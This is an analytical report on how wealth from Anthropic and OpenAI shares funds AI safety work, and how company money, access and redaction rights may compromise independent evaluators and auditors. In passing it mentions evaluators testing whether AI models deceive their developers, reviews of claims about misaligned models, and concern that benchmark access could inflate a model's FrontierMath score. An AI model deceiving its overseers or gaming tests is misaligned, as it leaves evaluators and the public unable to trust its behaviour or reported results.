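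| Put them in a blind trust | The donor, while the trust holds them | The trustee | Still the donor's choice, without knowing what the trust holds |
| Sell them | The buyer | The buyer | No longer depends on the company |

A pledge changes a donor's financial ties the least, because donors can usually change their minds until they hand over the shares. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*).

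Giving the shares to a nonprofit the donors control makes the gift irrevocable, but the size of the nonprofit's grants then depends directly on the company's share price. Suppose the nonprofit spends 5% of its assets each year, roughly the minimum for a US private foundation, and gives it all to safety groups. It would pay out $250 million a year at today's price, $500 million if the price doubled and $125 million if the price halved. If it sold the shares and held a broad mix of investments, it could pay out about $250 million a year whatever happened to the company.

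The Minderoo Foundation, the charity of the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest and Nicola Forrest, has a very strong tie of this kind to Fortescue, the iron ore company that Andrew Forrest founded. In June 2025, 53% of Minderoo's A$7 billion was in Fortescue shares, which produced 74% of its investment income that year. If Minderoo paid for research on the harm done by iron mining, the researchers would know that most of their grant came from an iron ore company. Fortescue pays dividends, so Minderoo can make grants without selling shares. A young AI company usually pays none, so a nonprofit that owns its shares has to sell some to raise cash, and its directors will care about the share price when they sell.

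Blind trusts work badly for one large holding, because the donor knows what went in and will assume it is still there until the trustee has had time to sell. Under US government ethics rules, an official who sets up a blind trust still has a conflict over the original assets until the trustee reports having disposed of them. The trust therefore becomes blind only when the trustee sells the holding, which the donor could do openly without a trust. A blind trust might still suit a donor who wants to avoid choosing when to sell, especially a board observer, who may know things about the company that other investors don't.

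Selling the shares ends the financial interest, even if all the cash goes to safety, because the cash is worth the same whether the company thrives or fails. But a donor who sells shares that have risen a lot normally owes tax on the gain, while a charity that receives the shares and then sells them pays little or no tax. The best arrangement for both independence and the grant budget is therefore to give the shares to a nonprofit that sells them soon afterwards. Moskovitz and Tuna may have done this, or they may have given the shares to a nonprofit that kept them.

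### The case against selling

The most obvious drawback of giving up the shares is losing influence, but a 1% shareholder has very little influence at Anthropic. The co-founders control 50.1% of the general vote, so a holder of 1% of the company would have around 0.5% of that vote. The figure would be slightly higher because some business partners hold non-voting shares, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely.

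Informal influence may matter more. Executives take calls from large early investors, and Moskovitz could attend board meetings as an observer, though the Times described that role in the past tense. A shareholder who calls for a slowdown can also be more persuasive than a critic with no money at stake. But Tallinn used to meet OpenAI's leaders regularly, apparently without having invested in the company. Executives will probably also listen to a donor who supplies much of the safety field's money, even if the donor owns no shares.

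The loss of money for safety is a much stronger objection. If Bass's figures are right, a nonprofit that sold the Anthropic stake for $500 million in early 2025 would have missed a gain of about $7.2 billion by mid-2026. That is more than 17 times what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025. Many safety groups would gladly accept some suspicion of bias for that much funding.

Nobody could have counted on that gain in early 2025, and a nonprofit that holds its shares in hope of another might see them collapse instead. It could also sell only part of its stake. If this nonprofit had sold half at the transfer, it would have had $250 million in cash and about $3.85 billion in shares by mid-2026, with half the exposure to Anthropic's price.

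Tallinn's insurance argument is also a reason not to sell, since AI shares should pay best if AI advances quickly and safety work becomes urgent. A nonprofit could keep much of that insurance by swapping its Anthropic shares for shares in a mix of AI companies and chipmakers. This would answer critics who suspect favouritism towards Anthropic, since the nonprofit's grantees would have less reason to favour it over OpenAI. But the nonprofit would still lose money if governments halted AI development, so the swap would not satisfy critics like Elmore, who want donors to fund campaigns for a pause.

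People who favor keeping the shares also worry about who would buy them. Tallinn invested partly to displace investors who don't care about safety, and selling lets such investors back in. When FTX's estate sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, the buyers included an Abu Dhabi investment company and a trading firm. But such buyers can't outvote the founders, and their money goes to the seller, so Anthropic gets no new money to build AI faster. A buyer indifferent to safety would do more harm at a company where shareholders choose most of the board, particularly if several safety donors sold at once.

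## 2026: wealth from Anthropic and OpenAI becomes a source of safety money

Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn were already rich when they bought into Anthropic, but many of the next large donors will have made their money by working there. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their shares to philanthropy and that about half of its staff take part in a share donation programme. The company has also put 5% of its shares into a fund of its own. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns about a quarter of OpenAI.

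If a safety group criticises how Anthropic tests a model, Tallinn can say that he owns shares but didn't decide how to test it, unlike Dario Amodei or the researcher who ran the tests. Founders and staff have jobs, reputations and friendships at stake as well as money, so even a group that trusted them to ignore the share price might worry about offending them.

Anthropic's February 2026 safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. But Transformer reported that Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, acknowledged that many employees were "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and could become a major source of donations for possible reviewers. A reviewer who owns no shares in Anthropic could meet the policy's condition while still depending on donations from employees who own them.

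Insiders may also make better donors. Leif Wenar, the Stanford philosopher who warned about paying people to hold you accountable, told Transformer he would be "very enthusiastic" about Anthropic staff spending money to improve their own industry, because they know it well. Staff can see which outside research changed how the company built a model and which reports nobody used.

### The founders' pledge

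Transformer's March 2026 estimate that the pledge was worth $37.8 billion is out of date. It combined a $380 billion valuation with a Forbes estimate that each co-founder owned about 1.8% of Anthropic. *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each holds about 240 million shares, based on the company's October filing. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) puts their combined holdings at 1.69 billion shares.

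The pledge therefore covers about 1.35 billion shares, worth $112 billion at the $83 offer price and $118 billion at the closing price on 23 November. That is about three times the March estimate, even though new shares had diluted each founder's stake to about 1.3%.

The filing calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't settled the timing, amounts or recipients. They may have to wait until November 2027 to sell all their shares, though they should be able to sell some after about six months.

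AI safety may not be the pledge's main purpose either. Amodei set it out in a January essay warning about AI's risks, where he argued that people who get rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic effects. He worried about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". A founder could keep the pledge by donating to fight poverty, without giving anything to safety groups.

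Keeping the promise would not weaken the founders' control of Anthropic either. A special share gives them a joint majority, and each founder keeps a say in it by retaining at least 2% of the ordinary shares he or she had at the listing, or about 4.8 million shares. A co-founder who gave away 80% would still have about 48 million.

### Staff gifts and the company's match

Anthropic adds three shares for each share a longer-serving employee pledges to charity, and one for each share a newer employee pledges. If a longer-serving employee gives 1,000 shares, worth about $88,000 on 23 November, charity gets 4,000 shares, worth about $351,000.

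TechCrunch, which Canelakes cites, estimated that staff had pledged $23 billion of stock at $95 a share and that the company would add about $53 billion. That is $2.30 for each dollar pledged, which implies that about two-thirds of the pledged stock came from people on the three-for-one terms.

Other shareholders bear the cost of the match, since the extra shares reduce their percentage ownership. Weinberg writes in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic has already reported a non-cash expense for its charitable commitments.

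Some staff give through donor-advised funds, and Pollard names Daffy as one of the providers that work with Anthropic. Putting shares into one of these funds is a firmer commitment than the founders' pledge, because the donor can't take them back. But the funds have no annual payout requirement, so the money can stay there for years before a working charity receives any.

The table gives the value of each promise at three share prices. The staff and match figures come from TechCrunch's estimates. The last column uses a Fortune report that the shares were about 45% above the offer price on 4 December.

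| Promise | Shares | At $83 (offer price) | At $87.64 (23 November) | At about $120 (4 December) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | 1,352m | $112bn | $118bn | $162bn |
| Anthropic's own fund | 847m | $70bn | $74bn | $102bn |
| Staff pledges | 242m | $20bn | $21bn | $29bn |
| Company match | 558m | $46bn | $49bn | $67bn |

Together they came to about $260 billion on 23 November and $360 billion eleven days later.

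Nobody has said how much of this money is for AI safety, but even a small fraction would be large compared with current funding. Suppose the founders gave away a tenth of their pledged shares in a year, and 5% of that went to safety groups. At the 23 November price, the groups would get about $590 million, slightly more than the $566 million that the eight funders in Manifund's survey gave in total in 2025.

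### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced the company's fund. Anthropic gave the fund 5% of its shares, and its board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 offer price, so the first addition could come at $124.50 a share. The price on 4 December was about 3% below that.

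This rule makes the fund unusually sensitive to the share price. If the price rose 50% from $83 and the board added the extra 2%, the fund would grow from $70 billion to about $150 billion.

The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, not a separate charity. Anthropic says this form lets it switch between kinds of giving. It also exempts the fund from the minimum yearly payout required of private foundations. In October, the company had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). A month later, Anthropic promised details of the fund's governance in the coming months.

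Unless Anthropic hands the decisions to someone else, its board will control the fund, so a safety group that took the fund's money would in effect be taking Anthropic's. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, and its trustees choose their own successors, as Zinner explains. Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested, which should make the board somewhat less influenced by the share price. But Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

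The fund may not matter much to safety groups. Anthropic keeps its safety research in-house because the work also has commercial value. Its example of a use for the fund is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts, and it has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation owns 25.8% of OpenAI. At the $850 billion valuation OpenAI had reached by spring 2026, the foundation's stake was worth about $220 billion, far more than the Anthropic founders' pledge was worth at the time. The Anthropic founders have only promised to donate their shares.

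The foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. That is less than 0.5% of the value of its stake. Not all of the money is for safety. The foundation also funds work on using AI to prevent and treat disease, and it hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving to lead that work. Its closest match to AI safety is what it calls AI resilience. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that this is one of the foundation's big areas and that Coefficient has also funded it heavily.

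Much larger figures for AI philanthropy also circulate, but they measure assets or hypothetical giving. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together had about $370 billion in assets, mostly shares, for philanthropy. If they gave away 10% of those assets annually, she calculated, that would come to $37 billion a year across all causes, which Berger rounds to $40 billion. At that rate, the OpenAI Foundation alone would have given about $22 billion in 2026.

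In 2025, OpenAI's lawyer asked the company's critics whether their backers held equity in competitors. A watchdog that took the foundation's money would face the same question, because the foundation's wealth is largely in OpenAI shares. The watchdog would have to explain any criticism of Anthropic and any silence about OpenAI.

### Who will choose the grantees

Few engineers have time to compare dozens of safety groups, so many will rely on professional grantmakers. Coefficient Giving has been preparing for them. When it changed its name in November 2025, it set up separate funds for causes such as AI safety, open to anyone giving more than $250,000 a year. It says its partnerships team, which works with outside donors, grew from two people to ten in 2025. Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project offer similar services to large donors to AI safety.

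Smith calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic executives and reports that people expect it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for the new money. Berger told Smith that Coefficient was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that he didn't think it had "the same personal stakes" in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. He had "basically no idea" how much would come from Anthropic's donors, because each of them will decide individually. In July he had said he didn't expect Coefficient to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role".

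Berger's denial fits Coefficient's finances in 2026, when most of its money still came from Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who had given up their Anthropic shares. The denial could become less accurate if Anthropic's founders start donating to Coefficient. A grantmaker that received several billion dollars a year from Anthropic's executives would have to think about losing them as donors, whatever its policy on its own investments.

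A shortage of grantmakers could concentrate power further. In late 2025, Coefficient had three grant investigators on its technical safety team, which made more than 200 grants that year, and Longview had six people choosing AI grants. One estimate is that 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants. Thousands of Anthropic employees may give, but if they all consult the same few dozen advisers, their grants could closely resemble those of one large donor.

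### Whether the money will favour technical research

Transformer expected MIRI, Evitable and PauseAI to get little of the proceeds from Anthropic shares. It quoted a commenter who expected donors in the AI industry to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Another critic feared that the money would pay for large numbers of technical researchers whose work would reassure lawmakers while the companies kept racing.

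Donors could produce this pattern without trying to protect their shares. People who think nobody should build frontier AI don't usually join Anthropic, and its employees spend their days on technical problems. They may fund technical research because they think it works.

The form of the gifts also makes it easier for employees to fund research than campaigns to change the law. Donor-advised funds generally give to charities, which under US law can do only limited lobbying and can't support candidates. If the company matches only gifts made through these funds, a research group gets up to four times as much as a campaign would at the same cost to the employee.

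Anthropic and its staff also spend money on politics. By March 2026 employees had given $401,250 to support four candidates, including Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, whom safety advocates regard as allies. The company gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. This spending suggests that the money will not go only to laboratory research. But the regulation Anthropic supports falls far short of a halt to AI development, and the $40 million came from the company, which can back the rules it prefers.

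The best reply is that there are many of these donors and they don't all agree. Former employees own shares too, and Anthropic let them take part in a sale of up to $6 billion in February. Some of the company's harshest critics, such as Jacob Coxon, used to work there. Campaign groups are also cheap to run. One dissenting shareholder could have covered the whole budget of PauseAI US in November by selling about 5,000 shares.

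Much of the money will probably go to causes that have nothing to do with Anthropic. In July, Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, to $1 billion because it expected much more money for such work. According to TNW, that was about half of what Coefficient planned to give away in 2026. Pollard reports that GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months preparing to grow, and that at least one Anthropic co-founder planned to donate to a US government savings programme for children. Spending more on malaria and poverty reduces both how much the donors can distort AI safety and how much they can contribute to it.

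### Share prices and safety budgets

Anthropic's shares fell 21% in three trading days, from $111.50 at the open on 19 November to $87.64 at the close two trading days later. If a safety group had been expecting a gift of 100,000 shares, the gift's value would have dropped from $11.2 million to $8.8 million, then recovered to about $12 million by 4 December. The group couldn't sensibly have signed a lease or hired ten researchers based on the initial $11.2 million value.

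TNW argued that a fall in AI shares would cut audit budgets just when audits were most needed, but that depends on why the shares fall. If they fall because a model causes a serious accident, the public will want more scrutiny and donors will have less money to fund it. If they fall because AI turns out to be less powerful than investors hoped, the dangers will shrink along with the budgets. Tallinn argues that if AI advances very quickly, the shares should rise along with the need for safety work.

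The accident is the worst case and also the one in which a safety group might help lower the share price by exposing what went wrong. At the 23 November price, a 10% fall would take about $26 billion off the four promises in the table. If donors had intended 5% of that for AI safety, the field would lose $1.3 billion. Even a group with no shares and no Anthropic donors would know that its report could cost its friends their funding.

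Having many donors doesn't protect a group from such a fall if those donors all hold the same shares, just as having several FTX regrantors didn't protect grantees in 2022. FTX's collapse also led to clawbacks of grants. Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity group SecureBio, told Transformer that this wouldn't happen to gifts of legitimately earned Anthropic shares if the AI boom ended. A group that sells donated shares at once and keeps a year's costs in cash can survive a crash, though its next grant may be much smaller.

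Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists now know not to rely too heavily on any one funder. In spring 2026, an Anthropic employee warned people in AI safety not to base career decisions on a stock market listing that might not happen.

### Early predictions

The listing settled some of the forecasts that people made in 2026, but most of those about bias will take years to check.

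| Prediction | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic would list its shares, possibly in October | It listed on 19 November |
| The founders' pledge would be worth $37.8bn (Transformer, at the February valuation) | Worth $112bn at the offer price |
| Anthropic founders and staff, with like-minded investors, would have $100bn to $200bn for charity | About $190bn on 23 November from founders, staff and the match alone |
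| The new donors would give away 10% of their assets a year | The OpenAI Foundation planned under 0.5% for 2026, and many Anthropic staff can't sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Groups that want to halt AI would get little of the money | Too early to tell |
| Within five years, more than 40% of AI safety nonprofits' money would come from Anthropic shares | Too early to tell |
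| Groups that call for binding limits on AI would grow more slowly than the rest of the field | Too early to tell |

Forecasts of the shares' value have been more accurate than forecasts of how quickly their owners would give. David Callahan, who edits Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give modestly or not at all in the early years because they are busy. Adam Nash, Daffy's chief executive, thinks AI workers will give sooner because they already see the effects of AI, though his company benefits if they open accounts. Their giving in 2027, once most staff can sell their shares, will be the first real evidence of how quickly they give.

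The last three predictions in the table come from critics who suspect that Anthropic's wealth will make the safety field friendlier to the company. Outsiders may struggle to check these predictions even in 2031. Public filings of donor-advised funds list the charities that receive grants but not the donor who recommended each grant, so a safety group could receive millions of dollars from Anthropic's staff without any public record of the connection. To test the predictions, researchers would need safety groups to publish how much of their money came from people who work at AI companies or own shares in them.

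## 2025 and 2026: rules on AI company money for evaluators and auditors

Safety groups decide for themselves whose money to take, and this choice matters most for groups that test AI models or report on the companies that make them. By late 2026, some of these groups refused money from both frontier AI companies and their staff. Others took company money or had published no rule on gifts from staff when Transformer checked in March.

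### Which groups take the money

METR has become stricter about gifts from AI company employees. In an earlier fundraising post, its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to gifts from lab employees as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. In March 2026 METR told Transformer that its ban on company money also covered anyone it worked with directly on major risk decisions, and that in practice it was usually stricter than that. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it now turns down gifts from any employee of a frontier AI company.

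METR does accept free use of the companies' models, which it describes as significant in amount and uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a company ended this arrangement, METR would have to pay to use its models, but that would probably be a smaller problem than losing a major donor.

Refusing company money also makes it harder to hire. Barnes wrote that METR needs researchers who could otherwise work at AI companies, where pay was "skyrocketing", so the amount it raises limits how many it can recruit. A group in this position needs very rich donors, and many of the richest donors to AI safety own AI shares.

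Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gets most of its money from grants and donations and some from large AI companies, including Google. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, refuses money from frontier AI companies and "currently" refuses personal gifts from their employees. The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had no published policy on such gifts in March.

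FAR.AI has rules for its contract work. In *We are committed to transparency*, it promises to name its funders in its papers. It also acknowledges that confidentiality agreements often prevent it from discussing its tests of unreleased models, but says it will never sign one that limits what it can say about publicly available models.

Some evaluators think AI companies should pay for evaluations. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair compensation, as in larger and older industries. This argument has some merit, because when a nonprofit tests a company's models for free, donors cover a cost the company could easily afford.

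OpenAI has paid some of its outside testers. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), it said that payment did not depend on what they found. A tester paid this way doesn't have to please OpenAI to collect the fee, but one who wants to be hired again still has a reason to avoid annoying the company.

### OpenAI's role in the FrontierMath benchmark

Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard unpublished mathematics problems, in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved under 2%. Epoch disclosed only then, in a revised version of its paper, that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

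OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians Epoch had paid to write the problems hadn't known this. After a forum user pointed this out in January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said the contract had barred Epoch from revealing the partnership until around the time of the o3 launch. He acknowledged that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

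Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Epoch planned to check this with 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see, but it was still finishing the set when the dispute began. Even if a company doesn't train on the problems, it can use them to choose between versions of a model, which could raise the model's score.

The public version of o3 solved only about 10% of the problems when Epoch tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had released a different version from the one it tested in December, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems, so the lower score doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. But outsiders couldn't easily tell how much of the gap came from each difference, and they had less reason to trust OpenAI after learning about the funding so late.

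Epoch signed a contract that let OpenAI control when people learned about its funding. Epoch could have taken the money and still avoided much of the damage by telling the mathematicians and the public about OpenAI's role in November. They could then have decided whether to contribute and how far to trust the scores. A group's promise to disclose company money is of little use unless it also refuses contracts that would delay the disclosure.

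### Indirect money from AI shareholders

Reviewers could meet Anthropic's condition of having no financial interest in the company and still depend on gifts from its staff. METR's ban on gifts from lab employees prevents the simplest form of this dependence. The ban also covers gifts made at an employee's direction, so an Anthropic engineer can't tell a donor-advised fund to send METR money.

These rules are harder to apply to pooled funds. METR's supporters include funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, which combine many people's donations and choose the recipients. If an Anthropic engineer gives to such a fund without mentioning METR, and the fund's staff later decide to support METR, the engineer has not directed the grant. METR's public wording therefore doesn't clearly rule the grant out, and METR might never learn where the money came from.

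METR also lists recommendations from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn. Under its rules, METR must refuse even $100 from a junior Anthropic employee but may accept a much larger sum from Tallinn, who holds billions of dollars of Anthropic shares. This distinction makes sense if METR mainly wants to avoid taking money from people whose work it reviews, but less sense if the worry is that donors want Anthropic's share price to rise.

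Some of METR's other donors work at Jane Street, which bought Anthropic shares from FTX's estate. They gave as individuals and may have had no personal stake in the purchase. Former Anthropic employees who kept their shares are a harder case, because the rule on METR's donation page mentions only employees. METR says it will disclose in each assessment any conflict of interest it could not remove, and those disclosures might include some of these ties.

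The Tarbell Center's rule has a similar gap. If many AI company employees start giving through Coefficient, Transformer's main funder, Tarbell could depend partly on money from people whose direct gifts it refuses.

Groups could measure this indirect dependence without asking for donors' names. A group could ask each pooled fund what percentage of its money comes from people with Anthropic shares, then publish the total. Suppose a group gets $6 million of its $10 million budget from pooled funds, and people with Anthropic shares supply 40% of the money in those funds. Those people account for $2.4 million, or 24% of the group's budget, even if none of them has ever given to it directly.

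### Proposed standards for AI auditors

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues set out stricter rules for outside auditors in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They want auditors to disclose financial relationships, and they want a cooling-off period before auditors can join an AI company or company staff can become auditors. They also propose standard contract terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and recommend urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

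They ask for more than independence. They define four levels of assurance, from audits that rely heavily on what the company says to audits thorough enough to rule out serious deception by the company. They think the best current AI audits reach only the lowest level. An auditor with no financial ties could therefore still be wrong because the company withheld something important.

Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo, Transluce and other groups that could get more work if auditing grew. They have an interest in recommending more audits, but many of the independence rules would restrict their own groups too.

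Brundage and colleagues also suggest a supervisory body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, which gave the firm a strong reason to please Enron.

US rules now ban audit firms from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Members of an audit team and their immediate families can't own the company's shares, and the lead partner must hand over the audit after five years. If a company hires a member of the audit team as chief executive or finance chief less than a year after they worked on its audit, the firm has to stop auditing it. Companies still pay their auditors, but independent directors must choose the firm and set its fee.

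*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR would probably fail an accountant's independence test. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. The specific US rules for auditors mostly concern money, jobs and close relatives, so a friendship wouldn't necessarily break them. But there is also a general test of whether a reasonable investor who knew the facts would trust the auditor to be impartial, and a tie between housemates or former partners might well fail it.

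AI safety is too small a field to apply such rules as strictly as accounting does. For now, keeping individual staff off work involving companies they have close ties to seems more practical than disqualifying a whole organisation.

A more radical change would be to stop companies from choosing who evaluates them. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), frontier companies largely decide what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and what the public sees. The paper recommends that companies fund the evaluations, so that taxpayers don't have to, but not choose which evaluator receives the money.

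Suppose a company pays $5 million for a yearly evaluation. If it hires the evaluator itself, a harsh report may cost the evaluator next year's $5 million. If the money goes into a common fund whose managers assign the work, the evaluator can criticise the company without losing its business. But the evaluator would then depend on the fund's managers, whom the industry might pressure. A single fund could also become as dominant as Coefficient is in AI safety, so evaluators would probably need other income too.

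States have started to write rules for AI auditors, but most of these rules do little about payment. Kalkar and colleagues describe a California law from September 2026 that lets evaluators apply for official recognition by showing that they are competent and independent. The law doesn't require any company to use them. A companion law requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. A bill in Ohio would create a voluntary licence for organisations that can show they are independent of the AI industry.

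### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman each promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like" access to their companies. Evaluators had usually worked outside the companies, with whatever models and documents a company chose to share. An evaluator inside the company might notice problems that nobody had thought to mention to outsiders.

Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, more than Coefficient spent on technical AI safety research in 2025. Anthropic said pooled or government money would be better but did not yet exist.

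Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so a finding that Claude was unsafe could disrupt Accenture's own business as well as upset the company paying for the evaluation. But $200 million is only about 0.3% of Accenture's yearly revenue of roughly $70 billion. The firm could survive losing the contract much more easily than a small nonprofit could, though the team doing the evaluations might not survive the loss.

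In October, Anthropic gave similar access to METR, whose staff it doesn't pay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees received company equipment and workspace. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets that standard better than Accenture does, at least financially. Anthropic also gave METR more access and more freedom to publish than it gave its other evaluators.

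OpenAI announced its embedded assessment programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit research lab is taking no payment for a six-week pilot, though OpenAI pays for computing power and provides devices and desks. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends.

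Goodfire studies the internal workings of AI models, and its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But an assessor has a reason to stay on good terms with a company that might one day buy it, and none of the rules on donations would address that incentive.

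The assessors had less access than many researchers had expected. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee contacts Apollo's team without prior approval, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with a safety complaint might well stay silent.

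OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce says its access isn't "employee-like". It plans to publish which of its requests for more access OpenAI refused, and to describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. These disclosures should help readers judge how much weight to give its report, but they can't make up for evidence Transluce never saw.

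### Who can change the reports

Companies have varied in how much control they keep over what evaluators publish. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing whether criminals could make its open model gpt-oss more dangerous, and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. Anthropic could veto Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), which reviewed its claims about misaligned models. It did not use the veto, and METR changed only some wording and details of method after Anthropic's feedback.

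The terms improved again for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out that November.

| Evaluation | The company's power over the report |
|---|---|
| METR on OpenAI's gpt-oss tests, October 2025 | OpenAI had to approve it |
| METR on Anthropic's misalignment claims, October 2026 | Anthropic could veto it or redact any part, but did neither |
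| METR on Anthropic's automated research, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could say whether its findings depended on it |
| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

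Redactions have a legitimate purpose, since a full report could reveal trade secrets or help someone misuse a model. The evaluator's right to tell readers about redactions is a useful safeguard, because a company that removes too much will look as if it is hiding something. This safeguard works less well when readers need the missing evidence to judge the conclusion. They then have to trust the evaluator, so its funding and friendships matter more.

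Apollo also needs formal confirmation from OpenAI before it can publish something an OpenAI employee said in conversation, unless it can verify the information independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. The requirement protects OpenAI from inaccurate remarks, but it also lets the company keep a true and embarrassing remark out of the report if Apollo can't verify it.

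A company can also exert control by delaying publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for a flaw that hackers could exploit. There is much less reason to delay a finding that the company broke a safety promise, particularly if it is about to release a model or sell shares.

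Transluce can take disputes over redactions to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's full report. The committee can see evidence that the public can't, but the foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, so the committee is not financially neutral about publishing information that could lower the company's value.

### Dependence on access

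Access to a company can be harder for an evaluator to replace than funding. If METR loses a donor who supplies a fifth of its budget, it can look for others, but only Anthropic can let it inspect Anthropic's internal systems. Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because the company could revoke its access at any time.

METR's critical reviews of Anthropic that autumn are evidence against the strongest version of this argument. If Anthropic had dropped METR after a harsh report, METR could have told the press, whereas a donor can decline to renew a grant without anyone noticing. But Anthropic was preparing to list its shares and wanted to look open, so its tolerance of criticism then may not show how it would treat an evaluator whose findings threatened a major product.

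Anthropic also has alternatives to METR. It signed a White House agreement in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and it could keep that promise by working only with Accenture. A company loses less by dropping its harshest evaluator when it has more evaluators to choose from.

Evaluators are in a stronger position when they work with several companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. If one of them refused to take part in the next report, its absence would be obvious, and METR could still publish its findings on the others.

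Payment and access also put different pressures on evaluators, so a rule about one can't replace a rule about the other. A group that takes no company money can still soften a report to keep its access, and a paid auditor with a legal right to see everything could do the same to keep its contract. Accenture faces both pressures because Anthropic controls its access and pays for its work.

Laws could make auditors' access depend less on companies' goodwill. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, according to Kalkar and colleagues, and a bill in Congress would require assessments every six months by licensed organisations. A company subject to such a law would have to give some auditor access, but it could still replace a critical auditor with a milder one unless someone else chose the auditor.

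Anthropic compared METR's team to the examiners who work inside large banks. In the United States, national banks pay the fees that fund their federal regulator, but they can't choose the examiners or make them leave. METR's staff work at Anthropic by invitation, so Anthropic can choose its evaluators and make them leave.
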